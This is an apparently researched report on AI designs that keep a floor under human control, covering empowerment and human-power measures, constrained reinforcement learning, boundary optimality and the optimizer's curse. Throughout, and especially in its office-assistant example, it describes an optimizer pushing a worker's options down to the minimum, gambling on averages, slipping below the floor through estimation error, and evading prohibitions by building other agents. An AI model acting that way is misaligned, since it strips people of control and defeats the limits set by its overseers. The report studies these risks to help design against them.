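# AI optimization that leaves people at the minimum permitted level of control

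## Human control as a floor under an AI's task

An AI agent that plans its own actions can open or close options for the people around it, sometimes only as a side effect of doing its job well. AI safety researchers have tried to measure numerically how much control people have over their surroundings, so that designers can include that measure in an AI's instructions. One way to use it is as a floor, where the AI maximizes some task reward on the single condition that its plan never leaves a person with less than a fixed amount of control.

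A floor of this kind guarantees people only the minimum. When preserving people's options conflicts with the task, the AI gets the most reward by reducing those options to the minimum, and an error in measuring them can then leave people below it. A designer can keep the hard floor, raise it to allow for measurement error, reward the AI for options above it, or abandon the design. Comparing these responses requires knowing what the measure of people's options captures and exactly what the floor forbids.

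### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the older of the two main measures in 2005 and called it empowerment: how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. They treated the world as a communication channel, with the person's actions going in at one end and a later state of the world coming out at the other. If different actions reliably produce different states, much information gets through. If everything the person tries ends in the same state, none does. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, in bits. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write it as

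empowerment(s) = max I(A; S | s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of actions, S is the state that follows them, and I is the mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the final state before the actions are known minus the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions at random. This random choice is used only to score the state, and the person isn't expected to act that way.

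In a world without chance, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach. Eight reachable states make 3 bits, and halving that number removes one bit. Du and colleagues describe a robot that operates four doors around a person. One door is too small to pass through, and two of the others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two passable doors that lead to different places.

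Empowerment can be calculated without knowing what the person wants, which is much of its appeal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses the influence of a person's actions on future states as the assistant's whole objective. But a measure that ignores goals can reward useless influence. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case with a board of seven switches and three time steps. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which makes eight choices per step, 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. The person might have any of four goals, none of which involves the switches, and while the board works the robot blocks the way to all four. If the robot freezes the board and unblocks the goals, the person can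 attain any of them with certainty, but empowerment drops to about 3.7 bits, so an AI that maximized empowerment would keep the board working and the goals blocked.

### Human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count attainable goals instead. They start from a list of goals a person might have, where each goal is a set of states of the world in which the person has got what they were after. For each goal the AI estimates the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. A goal already met scores 1. A goal that can no longer be met scores 0. Any other goal scores what it is expected to score one step later, times a factor below 1. The AI then raises each score to a power ζ greater than 1, adds the results and takes the logarithm:

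human power = log₂(p₁^ζ + p₂^ζ + … + pₙ^ζ)

Heitzig and Potham call this "individual power", though "human power" is plainer. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so 3 bits corresponds to 8 goals and 6 bits to 64.

For example, suppose a worker has four possible goals for tomorrow, which are to get the small meeting room, the large meeting room, the projector or the pool car. The worker is certain to get either room by asking for it, has a 50% chance of getting the projector, and can't get the car because it has already gone. With ζ = 2 and no delay, the scores are 1, 1, ½ and 0. Their squares add up to 2.25, so the worker's power is log₂ 2.25, or about 1.17 bits. If an AI assistant then gives the large room to someone else, the sum falls to 1.25 and the worker's power to 0.32 bits. Delay also reduces power. If every goal took one step longer,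 at a discount factor of 0.9, each square would be multiplied by 0.81, and the worker would lose 0.30 bits whatever the original total.

Setting the exponent ζ above 1 favours reliability. In the earlier paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with a person who can only choose between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. The two tosses have four possible outcomes between them, each with probability ½, which give 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. With ζ = 1, the two people would score the same. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry, since with k outcomes, full control by the person scores log₂ k and outcomes left entirely to chance score −log₂ k.

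Human power depends on a list of goals and a model of how the person behaves when pursuing each one, neither of which empowerment requires. The model can include mistakes. Heitzig and Potham work out the case of a person who chooses from a menu and sometimes picks the wrong item. If the person is about twenty times as likely to pick the intended item as any other single item, power peaks at a menu of roughly 19 items and then declines, because more choices bring more errors. Human power is therefore a more realistic measure than channel capacity, but its value is an estimate that depends on a model of a human being. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective on its own, and they point out that a robot maximizing goal attainment can game the choice of which goals to count.

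### Why a floor

An AI with only a task to maximize can take control away from people without anybody intending it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can no longer organize its own work. They also ran simulations on 400 random layouts of small grids, in which an assistant learned to help one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Compared with an assistant acting at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and what it was trained to do. The 96% came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. In one layout, a different assistant did harm only by failing to act. The bystander started out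 trapped in a corner by a box, and moving the box would never have helped the user.

The obvious remedy is to include people's control in the objective. Du and colleagues do this for the person being helped by adding a weighted empowerment term to the ordinary reward. Yang and colleagues tried an equal-weight sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and showed no significant change in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly in these layouts. They add that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize, and therefore none for how to set the weights.

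A floor may be easier to set than a weight. A weight is an exchange rate between task reward and human control, and few people could say how many points of scheduling efficiency one bit of a colleague's freedom is worth. A floor requires only a minimum level of control, and a level in bits can be read as a number of goals. A floor also leaves the AI with a task to pursue, which an AI devoted entirely to human power might neglect. Someone still has to choose the level. Yang and colleagues did not test a floor, so their experiment shows the difficulty with weights but not whether a floor would have done better.

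Heitzig and Potham's paper is about an AI that pursues human power directly, but they also suggest that an AI could optimize some other quantity on condition that long-term human power never decreases, or never falls below its starting value. In an appendix, they sketch a version in which the AI helps the person it works for but may take only actions that keep expected long-run power at least as good as if it stayed at today's level. They warn that such a condition might make the problem infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies it. That can easily happen. If a deadline tonight will cancel half of a worker's options whatever the AI does, then every plan, including doing nothing, violates a floor set at this morning's level. A floor set well below the starting level is less likely to cause this problem.

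Their condition applies to an aggregate over many people, which protects each individual less than a personal floor would. With their formula's inequality parameter set to 1, two workers with 3 bits each have an aggregate of 2 bits. The AI could reduce one worker to just above 2 bits and still comply, provided the other gained enough. From here on, this report considers a design that gives each affected person their own floor.

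### The office assistant

A single example will serve for most of the argument. An AI assistant runs an office's rooms, equipment and calendars, and one worker's options depend on how it does so. The worker starts with 6 bits of power, or 64 attainable goals. The floor is 3 bits, or 8 goals. If the assistant's plan leaves the worker with b bits, then

task reward = 100 − b²

The assistant earns 64 points for leaving the worker's options untouched and 100 for leaving the worker no choice at all (zero bits, a single goal). The numbers are only illustrative, but there is a reason for the reward to rise fastest at first. If the assistant must keep some room or hour free for every option, then taking the worker from 6 bits to 5 releases 32 such reservations, and taking them from 1 bit to 0 releases one. The gain in reward also shrinks, from 11 points for the first bit removed to 1 point for the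 last.

### What "never below" means

Safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error under safety limits, has a standard model for problems of this form, the constrained Markov decision process. An agent moves through a set of states. In each state it picks an action, which brings a reward and a cost and leads, with some probability, to a next state. A policy π is a rule for picking actions. In the notation of Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent must solve

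maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost, both with later steps discounted, and d is the limit. A floor becomes a limit once one counts lost power as the cost. In the office, let each step cost (6 − b)/6, so that the worker's full 6 bits cost nothing and zero bits cost 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 the weights of all future steps add up to 10, and a floor of 3 bits becomes a limit of d = 5.

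This formula constrains only the average across runs, so an assistant that left the worker with 6 bits in half of all runs and none in the other half would meet the limit exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives the example of an agent that can either stop or repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. If total damage must stay within 5 in every run, the best policy repeats the action five times and stops. If only the average must stay within 5, an optimal policy continues with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is 5, but about a third of its runs exceed that.

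Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify the stricter alternatives. One is to require that the total cost stay within the limit in every run, with probability 1. For the office, this rules out the gamble between 6 bits and nothing, but it still allows bad stretches within a run. Because of the discount, a plan that leaves the worker with all 6 bits for seven steps and with nothing forever after has a total cost of 4.8, which is within the limit of 5. Excluding that plan requires a floor that holds with certainty at every time step, since a limit on the expected cost at each step would allow the gamble again. Most people probably have this kind of floor in mind when they hear that an AI may never take someone below 3 bits. It is also the form most likely to be infeasible, because a burst pipe can close the meeting rooms under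 any plan.

A limit on the probability of any breach, say 5%, falls between a limit on the average and a requirement of certainty. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee such a probability, but that the two conditions are not equivalent. If the expected number of breaches per run is at most 0.05, then the chance of any breach is at most 5%. The reverse does not hold, because a plan that breaches twenty times in 5% of runs and never in the rest still averages one breach per run.

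Whatever form the floor takes, human power does not fully fit the standard model, a constrained Markov decision process, which treats the cost of each state and action as fixed. Human power depends on what the AI will do later. The worker's chance of getting the large room tomorrow, for example, depends on the assistant's policy for tomorrow, so changing the policy changes the cost of the same state. Results about the standard model therefore apply to a human-power floor only with some care. The office example avoids this difficulty by assigning each plan a fixed number of bits. The form of the floor also makes no difference in this example, because the reward curve penalizes uneven treatment: an even gamble between 6 bits and none earns 82 points on average, while a steady 3 bits earns 91. If the curve bent the other way, the gamble would earn more, and an average floor would allow it.

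## Why the best permitted plan lies at the floor

### Solving the office example

Without a floor, the office assistant maximizes its reward, 100 − b², by setting the number of bits b to 0. This earns 100 points and leaves the worker one attainable goal. Under a floor of 3 bits, the reward still rises with every bit removed, so the assistant removes bits until it reaches the floor, where it earns 91 points. This reduces the worker's attainable goals from 64 to 8. Nobody told the assistant to remove the other 56, but each tied up a room or an hour that the task could use, and the assistant earned no credit under its instructions for leaving them alone.

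The floor does help the worker, who would otherwise have no choices at all. Because it changes what the AI chooses, it is a binding floor. Optimization theory has a standard way of describing how hard such a floor binds. Drop the rule, and instead pay the assistant a price λ for each bit of the worker's power above 3, so that it maximizes

100 − b² + λ(b − 3)

The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as a bonus for each bit of power that people keep. When λ = 6, the assistant chooses the same b without the rule as it would under the rule. At b = 3, removing a little more power gains task reward at a rate of 2b = 6 points per bit and loses the bonus at the same rate, so the assistant has no reason to change b.

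At the optimum, the price and the surplus obey a condition called complementary slackness (slack is the usual word for surplus in optimization):

λ × (b − 3) = 0

Either the Lagrange multiplier for the floor or the worker's surplus control above it must be zero. If the worker has any surplus, the multiplier is zero, and the AI would have made the same choice with no floor. In the office example, a multiplier of zero would lead the assistant to choose 0 bits, which breaks the rule. The multiplier must therefore be positive, which leaves the worker with no surplus. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* derives this condition for problems in which the multiplier method gives the right answer. The office example is one of them because its reward curve bends downwards throughout and some plans give the worker more control than the floor requires.

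Economists call λ a shadow price. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* illustrate the term with a firm that makes goods from limited stocks of raw materials. The shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit, which equals the extra profit from having it. A material that the firm doesn't use up has a shadow price of zero. In the office, the limited resource is permission to take options away, and more of it would raise the assistant's reward by 6 points per bit.

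That rate applies to small changes. Lowering the floor by a whole bit, from 3 to 2, raises the reward by 5, from 91 to 96, while raising the floor from 3 to 4 lowers the reward by 7. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that loosening a limit always raises the reward by at most the shadow price per unit, and tightening it lowers the reward by at least that much.

The price also depends on the height of the floor. In the office example, it is always twice the floor, so a floor of 1 bit has a price of 2 and a floor of 5 bits has a price of 10. A higher floor therefore gives the assistant more to gain from getting around it, including through an error that overstates the worker's power.

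### The boundary optimality theorem

The office example has one variable and a smooth curve, but Fan and colleagues prove a similar result for constrained Markov decision processes with any finite number of states and actions. They assume that at least one policy keeps expected cost within the limit d, and that every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds it. Under these assumptions, every best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly d. They call this boundary optimality.

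The proof describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that the agent spends in each state taking each action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. The agent can mix two policies in any proportion by tossing a weighted coin once at the start and following the chosen policy until the end. The mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average of the two policies' occupancy measures.

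Now suppose that a best permitted policy π* had a cost below d. Let π_r be a policy with the highest reward of all, which by assumption costs more than d. Its reward must be strictly higher than that of π*. If the two were equal, π* would be a policy with the highest possible reward that also stays within the limit, and the theorem assumes that there is none. So let the agent follow π_r with a small probability w and π* otherwise. Expected reward goes up, because some of the weight has moved to a policy that earns more. Expected cost also goes up, but it stays within the limit as long as

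w ≤ (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*))

where J_c is expected cost. The right-hand side is above zero, because π* had cost to spare. Some mixture therefore stays within the limit and earns more than π*, which contradicts the claim that π* was best.

In the office example, suppose someone claims that the best permitted plan leaves the worker with 4 bits. That plan earns 84 points and uses 3⅓ of the 5 units of cost that the limit allows. The plan with the highest reward leaves the worker with nothing, earns 100 points and uses 10 units. The formula then allows w, the share of runs that use the highest-reward plan, to be as high as ¼. If the assistant uses the 4-bit plan in the remaining runs, the worker averages exactly 3 bits and the assistant averages 88 points. The mixture isn't the best plan either, since a steady 3 bits would earn 91, but it earns more than 84, which is enough to disprove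 the claim.

An agent can also use up a surplus without randomizing. Fan and colleagues show that if a small adjustment to a policy raises both reward and cost, an agent below its cost limit can make the adjustment, gain reward and stay within the limit. Starting from 4 bits of control, the assistant can take away half a bit, gain 3.75 points and remain above the floor.

The theorem is about the set of all policies. A neural network can represent only some of them, but the result still holds if the network can represent a policy as good as the best permitted one. Even then, training may not reach such a policy. In the experiment that accompanies the theorem, two of the three training methods settled well inside the limit.

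### From cost limits to human power

The theorem assumes a fixed cost for every state and action. Human power has no such fixed cost, and Fan and colleagues do not consider measures like it. However, their proof does not use everything they assume. The argument below is derived from their proof but is not one of their results.

The proof again starts with a supposedly best plan that leaves the person a surplus, and a forbidden plan that earns more. If the forbidden plan is mixed in with probability w, average reward rises in proportion to w, as before. The person's power may follow a curve as w increases, whereas expected cost followed a straight line, but the earlier proof needed straight lines only to calculate how large w could be. As long as power changes continuously, a small enough positive w won't use up the whole surplus. The mixture then still respects the floor and earns more than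 the first plan, so the first plan was not the best.

Heitzig and Potham's measure has the required continuity. One of the conditions they derive their formula from makes a goal's score depend continuously on the scores it might have a step later, and another makes a person's power depend continuously on each goal's score. Before the coin lands, the chance of attaining a goal is the weighted average of the chances under the two plans, so a small change in w changes every score, and therefore the person's power, only slightly. The logarithm could break this continuity only if all the scores could approach zero together, which can't happen because the list of goals always includes at least one that the present state already satisfies.

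With several floors, the conclusion is weaker. Suppose an assistant serves ten workers, each with their own floor, and would break at least one of these floors if allowed. The argument shows that at least one worker, but not necessarily all ten, ends up exactly at the floor, since a surplus for all ten would leave room for a better mixture. A floor that must hold at every hour of the day is also a set of many floors, so the argument puts the worker at the floor for at least one hour. The stronger conclusion holds when the task competes with each worker separately, for instance because it can use every free room, whichever worker might have wanted it. Then the assistant can gain by removing each worker's surplus separately, so all ten end up at their floors.

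### When people keep more than the floor

This result depends on a conflict between the task and people's options. When the plan with the highest reward already respects the floor, the floor doesn't bind and its shadow price is zero. Suppose the worker knows clients whom the assistant doesn't, and the assistant does best when the worker can choose among sixteen ways of meeting them. If the reward is 100 − (b − 4)², where b is the worker's control in bits, the assistant leaves the worker with 4 bits, one more than the floor requires. It leaves the extra bit only because doing so raises the reward, so the worker could lose that bit if the task changed.

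Some tasks give the AI a reason to increase people's options. An assistant that earns a point for every project the staff complete may find that people with more rooms, equipment and free hours complete more projects. It would then leave the worker all 6 bits, and might look for ways to add a seventh. If the AI scores the same whether the worker has 3 bits or 6, it has no reason either to take the surplus away or to leave it.

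It might seem that modest tasks would rarely come into conflict with people's options. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* discusses an AI that makes widgets. If its goal is to make as many as possible, it gains by dominating the world's widget industry. If its goal is to keep production v at 15, ordinary efficient work seems to be enough. But suppose its score is −(v − 15)². Its expected score is then

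−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

The AI can improve the second term through ordinary work. To improve the first, it must reduce the variation in output, which gives it a reason to control anything that might disturb production, including people. In the office example, suppose the assistant's target is 15 rooms in use each day, and the worker's free choice moves the number up or down by one with equal probability. The assistant then loses one point a day on average, and it can avoid that loss by removing the choice. A modest target reduces the conflict, but an AI that aims to hit the target exactly still has some reason to restrict people.

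### Two plans and a coin toss

People can also keep more control than the floor requires because the AI has few plans to choose from. Suppose the assistant has only two plans for running the office. The first leaves the worker with 6 bits and earns 64 points, and the second leaves 0 bits and earns 100. If the floor of 3 bits applies to every outcome, only the first plan complies, and the worker keeps 6 bits.

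This floor changes the assistant's choice, since without it the assistant would choose 0 bits, but the worker still has 3 bits of surplus. Complementary slackness fails here because it requires a smooth problem, and this one has only two isolated plans. Lowering the floor by one or two bits would gain the assistant nothing, while lowering it by all three would gain 36 points at once. Choosing between the plans at random doesn't remove the surplus either. The floor applies to every outcome, and the worst possible outcome falls from 6 bits to 0 as soon as the second plan has any probability.

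Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, use a strict rule of this kind for an agent whose total benefit over a run must reach a threshold. Their planner tracks how much benefit is still needed to reach it. At each step, the planner may use only actions that keep the threshold within reach whatever happens next. Under that rule, the agent can't risk a forbidden result in one run and make up for it with good results in others.

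If the floor applies to the average level of control, the assistant can toss a fair coin between the two plans. This meets the floor exactly and earns 82 points on average instead of 64, but it leaves the worker with no choice at all in half of all runs.

A floor on human power measured before the coin toss would allow something worse. Let p be the probability that the assistant follows the first plan. One goal is attainable under both plans and scores 1. The other 63 are attainable only under the first plan, so each scores p. With ζ = 2 and no delay, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the worker log₂(1 + 63p²) bits, which is exactly 3 when p = ⅓. The assistant could therefore leave the worker with no power in two runs out of three, and would average 88 points. This is possible because the floor applies at only one moment. The objective that Heitzig and Potham propose adds up power over all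 later times, so it would also include the worker's power after the coin lands.

Coin tosses like this one are ordinary solutions to problems with limits on averages. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves, for a network of sensors with limits on long-run averages, that a single random choice among policies at the start is enough to reach the optimum. The choice needs at most one more policy than there are independent binding limits, so with one binding floor it needs at most two plans. The harm in unlucky runs can be large. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a case in which the best policy under a limit on expected cost spends twice its budget with probability ¼.

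An agent can gamble in this way without a coin by relying on chance events in the world. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two cave tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of rocks, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. In half of runs it detects rocks in tunnel A, which raises the expected cost of entering to 8. The rover could still take tunnel B, but the best policy under the average limit sends it into tunnel A anyway. In the other half, the sensor finds no rocks and the expected cost of tunnel A is only 2, so the average is exactly 5.

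Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". They fix it by applying the limit again at every later point, using what the agent knows by then, and they prove that at least one of the best policies then uses no randomness. Applying the floor again after the coin lands would likewise stop the office assistant from following the second plan, and the worker would keep 6 bits.

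That protection lasts only while the assistant has few plans to choose from. If it discovers a third plan that leaves 4 bits and earns 84 points, it will switch to it, even under a floor on every outcome. If it discovers a plan that leaves 9 goals, or 3.17 bits, it can earn almost 90. Each new plan between the floor and the current choice brings the worker closer to 3 bits, and a more capable planner will usually find more of them. Once the assistant can adjust the worker's options in small steps, it no longer needs mixtures, because it can gradually lower the worker's power to 3 bits without going below the floor in any outcome.

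### Earlier versions of the idea

AI safety researchers made the general point well before anyone proposed a floor in bits. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them, and Russell compared it to the story of King Midas. A floor limits how extreme the value can be, but the system still has the same reason to move towards that extreme.

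Yudkowsky (2016) named a related problem *edge instantiation*. He hypothesized that for most goals people might write down for an advanced AI, the highest-scoring plan lies at an edge of the range of possible plans, where it looks strange to the people who wrote the goal. He also expected the problem to be hard to patch. For example, an agent whose goal is to get water into a cauldron might flood the workplace. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it might build other agents to move the rest.

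According to a companion page, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the AI's best plan after such a patch tends to resemble the old one, changing only as much as it must to escape the prohibition. The page gives three conditions for this: the AI searches for plans by their results, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans, and the AI has no complete account of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a designer who wants to keep an agent out of the centre square can check every other square on the board.

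A floor on human power is better than most prohibitions because it rules out a result, whatever the method. An assistant that may not leave the worker below 3 bits of power can't evade the limit by building another assistant, provided the measure counts what the second one does. But without the floor the assistant would have chosen 0 bits, and 3 bits is the closest permitted outcome to that. The floor also has no effect on anything the measure leaves out.

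Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a formal version of this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, each with a lower bound, and a person is better off with more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A robot maximizes an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. If the state of the world settles as the robot works, every other attribute ends at its lower bound.

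Suppose an unmentioned attribute stayed above its lower bound in the final state. The robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that does count, so the state could not have been final. In the office example, the worker's options are the unmentioned attribute and the floor is its lower bound. The proof works only because the attributes compete for resources, just as the office example assumes that every option takes up a room or an hour.

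Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this outcome is unsurprising and may not even be bad. Their main example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only the first two, leaving out diversity and well-being, the hardest of the four to measure. As the system optimizes, total value first rises and then falls.

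In this example, if no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and none of the other two, diversity and well-being, for a total of 14.1. An equal division would give 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If diversity and well-being each have a floor of 3, the system leaves both at exactly 3, and the total is 18.8. A high enough floor can therefore prevent most of the loss, even though the system never leaves an unrewarded attribute above it.

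A second theorem in the paper also depends on how low the lower bound is. It applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, for any level of well-being, however low, some lower bound would let the robot push the person below that level. The damage therefore has no limit unless something stops the unmentioned attributes from falling.

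The supplement to the paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), considers a robot that must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If its objective also values the remaining attributes as the person does, the person benefits from whatever the robot gains. The nearest equivalent in the office is a floor of 6 bits. With that floor, the assistant earns 64 points and the worker loses nothing.

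## How estimation error takes people below the floor

### Spread and error

So far, the office assistant has had exact figures for how much power each plan leaves the worker. A real assistant would have to estimate them, and the worker could then end up below 3 bits in two ways.

People can fall below the floor even when the assistant makes no estimation error. Suppose a plan leaves the worker with 2 bits on busy days and 4 bits on quiet days, which are equally common. The assistant correctly calculates an average of 3 bits, but the worker has less than that on half of all days because outcomes vary around the average. A floor that applies at every step prevents this shortfall. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call such a floor a hard constraint in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. It rules out the plan because the assistant's own forecast includes the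 busy days.

People can also fall below the floor because the estimate itself is wrong. The assistant may calculate that a plan leaves 3 bits every day when it actually leaves 2.5. A hard constraint doesn't prevent this, because the assistant checks its own estimates against the floor, and they all pass. Better data would reduce this error, but not the variation between busy and quiet days.

### One plan at the floor

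Suppose the assistant has only one kind of plan, which it can adjust in small steps. Its estimates of the worker's power under that plan are all off by the same unknown amount, and are as likely to be too high as too low. The assistant lowers the worker's power until the estimate is at the floor of 3 bits. If the estimate is 0.4 bits too high, the worker has 2.6 bits, and if it is 0.4 bits too low, the worker has 3.4. Across many such offices, half of the workers are below the floor, and each stays there until somebody finds the error.

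A more accurate assistant makes the shortfall smaller but doesn't change these odds. Suppose the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. When the assistant counts 8 attainable goals, the true number is then between about 5.7 and 11.3 roughly two-thirds of the time. Workers below the floor are 0.4 bits short on average, which leaves them with about 6 goals.

The risk that a worker is below the floor drops quickly as the estimate rises above it. If the estimate is half a bit above the floor, the worker is actually below it in 16% of cases. With a full bit of surplus this falls to about 2%, and if the assistant leaves all 6 bits alone, to about one in a billion. Measurement error is therefore a serious problem mainly when an AI gains by reducing people's control to the floor.

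### Choosing among many plans

The worker is more likely to end up below the floor when the assistant can choose between plans. Suppose one kind of plan moves all meetings to the morning, another pools equipment between teams, and the errors in their estimates are independent. The plans are equally good, in that each scores 100 − b² if it leaves the worker with b bits of power. The assistant adjusts both until it estimates that each leaves the worker 3 bits. If it has overestimated the first by 0.4 bits and underestimated the second by the same amount, the first actually leaves the worker 2.6 bits and scores 93.2 points, while the second leaves 3.4 bits and scores 88.4. Both plans appear to comply, so the assistant picks the first because it frees more rooms, without detecting either error.

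An optimizer is prone to selection error when it takes the most rewarding plan among those that seem to respect the floor. It will tend to choose a plan for which it has overestimated how much power people keep, because the overestimate made the extra reward possible. If each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low, then with two plans a worker stays above the floor only if both estimates are too low, which happens one time in four. With ten plans, all ten estimates are too low only one time in 1,024.

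The size of the shortfall depends on the largest of the errors. For n independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula for the average of the largest, which simplifies to

average largest error = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. The formula covers each possible value x of the largest error, where one of the n errors is at x and the other n − 1 are below it. With a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the office assistant's choices are as follows.

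| Equally good plans | Average largest error, in standard deviations | The same in bits | Worker's true power | Attainable goals | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 bits | 8 | 91 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 2.23 bits | 4.7 | 95 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.75 bits | 3.4 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.38 bits | 2.6 | 98 |

The assistant reports 3 bits in every row. Each tenfold increase in the number of plans takes fewer bits from the worker than the last, but a capable planner may consider very many plans. With a million plans, the largest error averages about 4.9 standard deviations, which would leave the worker with 0.6 bits, or about 1.5 goals. The shortfall is proportional to the standard deviation of the assistant's errors, so halving that standard deviation would halve the shortfall.

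These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the plans are equally good. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. A thousand plans that differ only in the minute a meeting starts will share nearly all their errors, so they count as closer to one plan than to a thousand. If large errors are more common than a bell curve implies, the shortfall is worse than the table shows.

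Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The auction version is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize's value tends to win and overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) summarizes a review of the evidence. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In another set of experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money, as expected if the largest error grows with the number of estimates.

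*Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, distinguishes two kinds of estimation error. The first is the gap between the best estimated value and the true value of the best option. The second is the gap between the chosen option's estimated value and its true value. The second matters for a floor because the worker has to live with the plan the assistant chose, whether or not a better one existed.

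The optimizer's curse is weaker when the plans differ more in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives results for a decision maker who chooses the option with the highest estimated value out of three. If the three are equally good, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart, because the decision maker then nearly always picks the best option. The original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error. In the office, if one kind of plan is far more rewarding than the rest, the assistant will choose it whatever the errors are, and the worker's odds of falling below the floor return to roughly even. If many plans are nearly equally good, small errors determine which one the assistant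 chooses.

### Underestimated costs in safe reinforcement learning

Experiments in safe reinforcement learning show the same bias, which researchers can detect by comparing an agent's estimated cost with its actual cost. If cost is defined as lost human power, an agent that underestimates it makes the same mistake as an assistant that overestimates the worker's options.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and clear demonstration of how estimation error can lead an agent to violate a limit. The agents studied learn with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that stands in for the limit. Training alternates between two steps. The agent adjusts its policy to increase its estimated reward minus the multiplier times its estimated cost. Then the multiplier rises if the estimated cost is over the limit and falls if it is under. Both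 steps rely on a neural network that estimates the total future cost of each action.

Whenever the multiplier is above zero, the agent favours actions with a low estimated cost. This makes the estimates for its chosen actions too low on average, even if the network's errors average out to zero. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 5, and the network's estimate for each is either 4 or 6, with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the other, so it averages 4.5. The bias can then accumulate, because the network learns the cost of one step partly from its own estimate for the next. An underestimate near the end of a run therefore lowers the estimates for the steps before it.

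Wu and colleagues also point out that estimation error matters more when an agent has to stay within a limit than when it only has to rank actions. An agent that overestimates the reward of every action by 10 points still ranks the actions correctly, but it has to compare cost with a fixed number. If the limit is 25 and the true cost is 26, an estimate of 24 makes the multiplier fall when it should rise. The same problem applies to a floor of 3 bits, which is also a fixed number.

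To measure the bias, Wu and colleagues trained SAC-Lag, a standard agent of this type, on two example tasks. During training, they ran its current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the network's estimate. The network severely underestimated the cost, and the agent often exceeded the limit.

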